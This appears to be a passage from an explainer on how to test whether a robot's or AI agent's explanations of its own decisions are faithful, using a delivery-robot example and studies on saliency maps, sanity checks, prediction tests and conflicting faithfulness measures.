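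A robot would need self-simulation to work for movements. Language models could simulate their own single-word or multiple-choice answers but failed on longer responses. A robot's movement over several seconds is more like a long response, and it also depends on what the robot will see along the way. Robots may therefore be able to report their next command well before they can report a whole reach or turn.

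Researchers could test these conditions in a simulated arm, for example by training it to set its speed using hidden random weights for the distance to a person, the object's mass and the room's brightness. They would vary each factor separately to measure the rule the arm had learned, then ask the robot to report its weights. Training it to report some rules and testing it on others would show whether the improvement in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment also occurs for movement.

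A second model, preferably a near twin of the first, would need to receive the same recordings of the arm. If it reported the weights equally well, the robot's report could still be correct, but the owner would gain nothing from asking the robot instead of the second model. The researchers would then change the arm's rule without retraining the robot's reports. A robot with real access to its rule would report the new weights, while one that relied on remembered behaviour would still report the old ones.

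## How to test an explanation against the policy

A delivery robot in an office building takes a long corridor in the daytime and a short one at night, and nothing else affects its choice. But the robot says it takes the long corridor when people are near. This explanation is false, but it is hard to refute just by watching the robot, because the building is busy in the daytime and nearly empty at night. The robot's engineers don't know its real rule, so they have to find the error by testing.

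### Comparing the explanation with a log

The cheapest test is to predict each recorded action from the explanation and count how often the prediction is right. Suppose the engineers have a log of 1,000 decisions:

| Situation | Decisions | Corridor taken | Corridor predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, people near | 480 | long | long |
| Night, nobody near | 480 | short | short |
| Day, nobody near | 25 | long | short |
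| Night, people near | 15 | short | long |

The explanation is right 960 times, so it scores 96 per cent. But it is wrong in all 40 decisions where the two rules point to different corridors. If the four situations were equally common, it would score 50 per cent, the same as random guessing, while the true rule would still score 100 per cent.

The engineers could find the error in this log by scoring each situation separately. Hayes and Shah would count the 15 night-time decisions as false positives and the 25 daytime ones as false negatives. If the two conditions had coincided all 1,000 times, as the tape and the light did for the corridor robot, no way of scoring the log could distinguish between the rules.

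Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume two models make the same decisions only if they reason in the same way. A robot that follows the clock and a robot that avoids people would break this assumption, because they would make the same choice for different reasons in 960 of the 1,000 decisions. The assumption is safer if the test covers every possible situation, but a log rarely covers them all.

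Asking the office staff would measure how plausible the explanation is rather than how faithful it is to the policy, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep the two apart. The staff might well prefer the false explanation, since avoiding people is a more sensible reason for a detour than the time of day.

### Changing the factor named in the explanation

To test whether the presence of people affects the robot's route, the engineers could clear the building at noon and send the robot on a delivery. It would still take the long corridor. If they stood near the robot at midnight, it would still take the short one.

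This doesn't take many trials. If the explanation were true but the robot ignored its rule at random one time in ten, the chance of it taking the long corridor three times in a row with nobody near would be only one in a thousand. The trials would refute the explanation, but to find the right one, the engineers would have to change other factors, such as the robot's clock.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used interventions to test explanations of agents that play Atari games. The explanations came from *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence.

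Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims in versions of the games that let an experimenter move objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at such gaps. But when they moved the bricks and the gap sideways, the highlighting became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. The highlighting seemed to depend on location rather than on the gap.

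In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the on-screen score. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, for example by freezing it or showing random numbers. The agent played worse by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The display therefore affected the agent's play, but the strength of the highlighting didn't show how much.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent pays attention to enemies near it. Moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed how strongly the maps highlighted them, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039.

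In the Breakout and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues measured changes in the map rather than in the agent's moves. They showed that the maps don't support the claims, but the Breakout agent might still aim at gaps. The engineers should watch which corridor the delivery robot takes.

An intervention can also change more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. If the robot judges the time of day by brightness, and the engineers switch on the lights when they visit at midnight, it will take the long corridor and the false explanation will seem confirmed. A control trial with the lights on and nobody near would reveal the mistake.

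Testing one factor at a time can miss a cause, as it could with Debrief. If the robot took the long corridor in the daytime or whenever people were near, clearing the building at noon would not change its route, although clearing it at night would. The engineers therefore need to test day and night, each with and without people nearby.

Researchers can also intervene on a neural network's activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the concepts active in a language model when it answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. Finding the same concepts in both cases doesn't establish that they cause the answer, so the paper also removes the shared concepts and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. If the probability barely falls, there is little evidence that the concepts supported the answer.

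### Changing the policy

An explanation that depends on what a policy has learned should change when somebody scrambles the policy's weights or retrains it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for image networks. The test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, in all layers or one layer at a time, and compares the new explanations with the originals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another version, in which researchers train a second network on the same data with shuffled labels and compare the two networks' explanations.

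Some methods clearly fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that SplitLRP produced nearly the same maps after the weights in three layers were randomized, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1. A method in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) passes. When random values replaced part of a trained image classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0 to 1.5 per cent, and the correlation between its old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0.

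Huber, Limmer and André ran the test on agents for four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021). They compared five methods of drawing saliency maps, all of which alter parts of the image and measure how the agent's output changes. Most of the methods passed, but maps from Noise Sensitivity changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice. Noise Sensitivity adds up changes in the values of all the actions. When they used only the value of the chosen action, the maps depended far more on what the layer had learned.

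The test can find methods that ignore the policy, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is true. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. The result also depends on the images. A method called guided backpropagation failed the original test but passed a modified version in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images designed to contain several objects.

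The delivery robot might also pass. Suppose a text generator receives the corridor the robot chose and has learned to mention people whenever that corridor is the long one. If the engineers scramble the policy, the robot will choose different corridors and the explanations will change too, even though the generator has no information about the robot's reasons.

A better version would compare two policies when they choose the same corridor. The engineers could train a second robot that actually avoids people, then send both robots out at noon in a crowded building. Both should take the long corridor, but their explanations should differ. The text generator would give the same reason for both, which would expose the error.

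### Planting a known flaw

The engineers could also build a robot with a known flaw and check whether its explanations reveal it. They could then compare the explanations with a known right answer, as researchers did with planted rules in the experiments on language models.

A good planted flaw is hard to notice without the explanation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes several attempts to plant one in an agent that plays Space Invaders. When the researchers hid half of the screen from the agent, it played only in the visible half, which anyone could notice. Hiding the bullets made it shelter under the barriers for most of the game. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent eventually learned where they were. Hiding the enemies kept it from ever learning to play well.

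Finally, the researchers hid the agent's own ship from it. After 160 million steps of training, this agent scored almost as well as a normal one, and people couldn't identify it by watching. In the user study, 60 people who weren't machine learning experts watched both agents and guessed which had a malfunction and what it couldn't detect. They then saw explanations of ten moments from each agent's game and assessed the agents again. Each explanation showed how the screen would have to differ for the agent to act differently. Half the participants saw images generated for this purpose, and half saw similar moments from recorded games. Asking everyone before and after helps show how much they learned from the explanations and how much they already suspected.

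For the delivery robot, the engineers could train a copy to choose by the time of day, using data in which daytime and people coincide as often as in the real building. If the copy's explanations mention people, the explanation method can't be trusted on this question. But to plant this flaw, the engineers would already have to suspect that the original robot relies on the time of day. A planted flaw tests an explanation method only for similar flaws. If they instead made a copy that couldn't detect wet floors, its explanations might reveal that flaw while the error about people stayed hidden.

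### Asking people to predict the next action

A true explanation should help people predict what the robot will do. To test this, researchers show two groups the same robot behaviour, but give only one group explanations. Both groups then predict the robot's actions in new situations. This is more informative than asking people whether they like an explanation, because it tests what they can do with it.

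The result depends largely on which situations are tested. On an ordinary week's deliveries, people who believed the delivery robot's explanation would predict the right corridor 96 per cent of the time, but if the four combinations were equally common, they would be right only half the time. Someone in the group given no explanation who had noticed the pattern of day and night would be right every time, so believing the explanation would lead to worse predictions than having none.

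In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw ten situations with explanations, then predicted an agent's actions in ten others without them. The second part tests whether people learned something that carries over to new situations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the same people predict a language model's answer first without its explanation and then with it. Using the same people removes differences between groups, but their second prediction may be better just because they have had longer to think. Participants are told to predict the model's answer even if they believe it is wrong, since otherwise the test would measure their own knowledge.

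The Space Invaders study cites earlier work in which people who used explanations to predict an agent's actions sometimes did worse than random guessing, because successful agents may play in ways people find unintuitive. In *ACTER* (2024), participants had to identify and correct an agent's failures. Explanations that included a better sequence of actions didn't help non-experts significantly more than explanations that only identified the actions that caused the failure.

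*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested a teaching method from mathematics lessons, in which pupils learn by correcting wrong answers. In the study, 39 participants learned how two simulated robots choose their routes. One robot was a taxi that avoided mud and could use recharging stations, and the other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that participants couldn't rely on common sense.

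Participants watched demonstrations and took practice tests with feedback. In the practice tests, one group predicted the robot's route, another predicted it and explained their reasoning, and the third corrected a wrong route and explained the error. The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study. Everyone took a final test immediately, and 30 people returned for another after 1 to 1.5 days.

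The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. On the second test, the two groups that had written explanations did slightly better than on the first, while the other group did slightly worse. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes), though Narayan takes them as a sign of better memory. Narayan estimates that the study needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps as many as 40. On the first test, the choice of robot made a clear difference, and people found the taxi's routes much easier to predict.

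Because every group saw demonstrations, the study also can't show how much demonstrations help compared with no explanation. Most people who wrote down their reasons considered the costs and rewards of each route, and they generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or just restated the goal. This suggests that understanding the costs and rewards is useful, but the study can't show whether reasoning this way caused the better predictions or whether better predictors tend to reason this way.

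Researchers sometimes use language models in place of people because human studies are slow. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation. If a model can already guess the robot's action from the situation, a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation helped. Mayne and colleagues account for this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation, but they caution that the comparison describes the average case. An average may not be enough for a robot whose rare mistakes can injure someone.

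### When the measures disagree

Researchers have many ways to turn tests like these into a single score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these, *sufficiency*, measures how far the model's output falls when only the factors named in an explanation are kept. Another, *comprehensiveness*, measures how far it falls when those factors are removed. A good explanation should produce a small fall in the sufficiency test and a large one in the comprehensiveness test.

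Suppose a different robot is carrying a fragile load in the daytime with people near. Its chance of taking the long corridor depends on which of these facts its policy receives:

| Facts the policy receives | Chance of taking the long corridor |
|---|---|
| All three | 90% |
| Daytime only | 60% |
| People only | 30% |
| People and fragile load | 90% |
| Daytime and fragile load | 60% |

"Because it is daytime" is the better explanation on sufficiency, since keeping only that fact lowers the chance by 30 points, while keeping only the presence of people lowers it by 60. "Because people are near" is better on comprehensiveness, because removing the people lowers the chance by 30 points, while removing the daytime doesn't change it.

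Both results are correct, but they suit different purposes. Somebody who wants the robot to take the short corridor needs to know what would happen if the people left, while somebody guessing its route from the time of day alone needs the other explanation. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the choice of measure must be justified by the setting, for example by the US rules that require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan.

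Small details of a test can also reverse its result. Huber and colleagues covered an entire game image, then uncovered it about 1.2 per cent at a time, starting with the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's value estimate recovered. In Pac-Man, maps from the Occlusion Sensitivity method scored 3.08 when the cover was black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the cover was random noise, they scored 0.54, compared with 0.85 for random maps. Occlusion Sensitivity also covers parts of the image in black, so the test with the black cover probably favoured it.

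In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested the faithfulness measures themselves. They changed what language models treated as true, mostly by putting new facts in the prompt. For example, one version of a model might treat Rihanna as a researcher and another might treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good measure should give the first version's explanation a higher score if it mentions research than if it mentions law.

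One study tested seven measures for judging explanations on two models and four tasks, for eight cases in total. Each measure had to pick the better of two explanations, so a random choice would be right half the time. No measure beat chance in every case. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks that its answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases. No measure did significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

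Some measures scored close to zero because they give only a yes or no verdict. Both explanations often get the same verdict, and the scoring counts a tie as a failure, so a low score doesn't mean that a measure usually rated the false explanation higher. One measure replaces the reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On simple facts with one of the models, it succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time as a yes/no test and 82.4 per cent when it measured how much the answer's probability changed.

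The benchmark's edits did not always work. In the analogy task, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly true explanation than to the false one less than half the time, so the results for that task are hard to interpret.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) also found that two measures gave opposite results for about 48 per cent of the explanations in one set of questions. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures. However, agreement between them is limited evidence if they all use the same unrepresentative situations. For example, the overlap between daytime and the presence of people in the delivery robot's log would affect every measure that relied on it.

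### Testing a physical robot

The delivery robot is easy to test because a wrong choice only makes its trip longer. If a driverless car explains that it braked for a child, engineers can't send a child into the road to check the explanation. They can use a dummy on a closed track, but each scene takes time to set up, and the car may not respond to a dummy as it would to a child.

Engineers can also edit the car's recorded camera images, as Foutter and colleagues did when they added hazards to road scenes. This is safe and allows thousands of trials, but the edited image has to match the data from the car's other sensors. If they erase a child from the camera image but leave the radar reading, the car may still brake because of the radar. Such tests are also open-loop, so they show only the car's first response.

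A simulator can show what happens next, but its differences from the real world may lead to false conclusions. Suppose the engineers add simulated people to the delivery robot's corridor and it ignores them. Its policy may not take people into account, or its detector may not recognise the simulated figures. Before the test, the engineers should check that the detector responds to simulated people as it does to real ones. A few trials in the real building would then show whether the result holds there.

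The order of trials matters for a robot with memory. If it has just met a crowd in a corridor, it may avoid that corridor for an hour after everybody has left. The engineers would have to reset its memory between trials, or wait for the effect to fade, to find out whether the people near it now affect its choice.

An update to the policy can also make a true explanation false. For example, a robot that used to avoid people might follow the clock after an update. If nobody retrains the explanation system, it will keep mentioning people. Its agreement with the log will fall only from 100 to 96 per cent, so an alarm set to go off below 95 per cent will not go off. The engineers can catch the change by keeping a fixed set of test situations, with all four combinations equally common, and running them after every update. On that set, agreement falls from 100 to 50 per cent. A robot that keeps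 learning while it works has no separate updates, so the engineers would have to repeat the test on a schedule, and its explanations could become false between tests.
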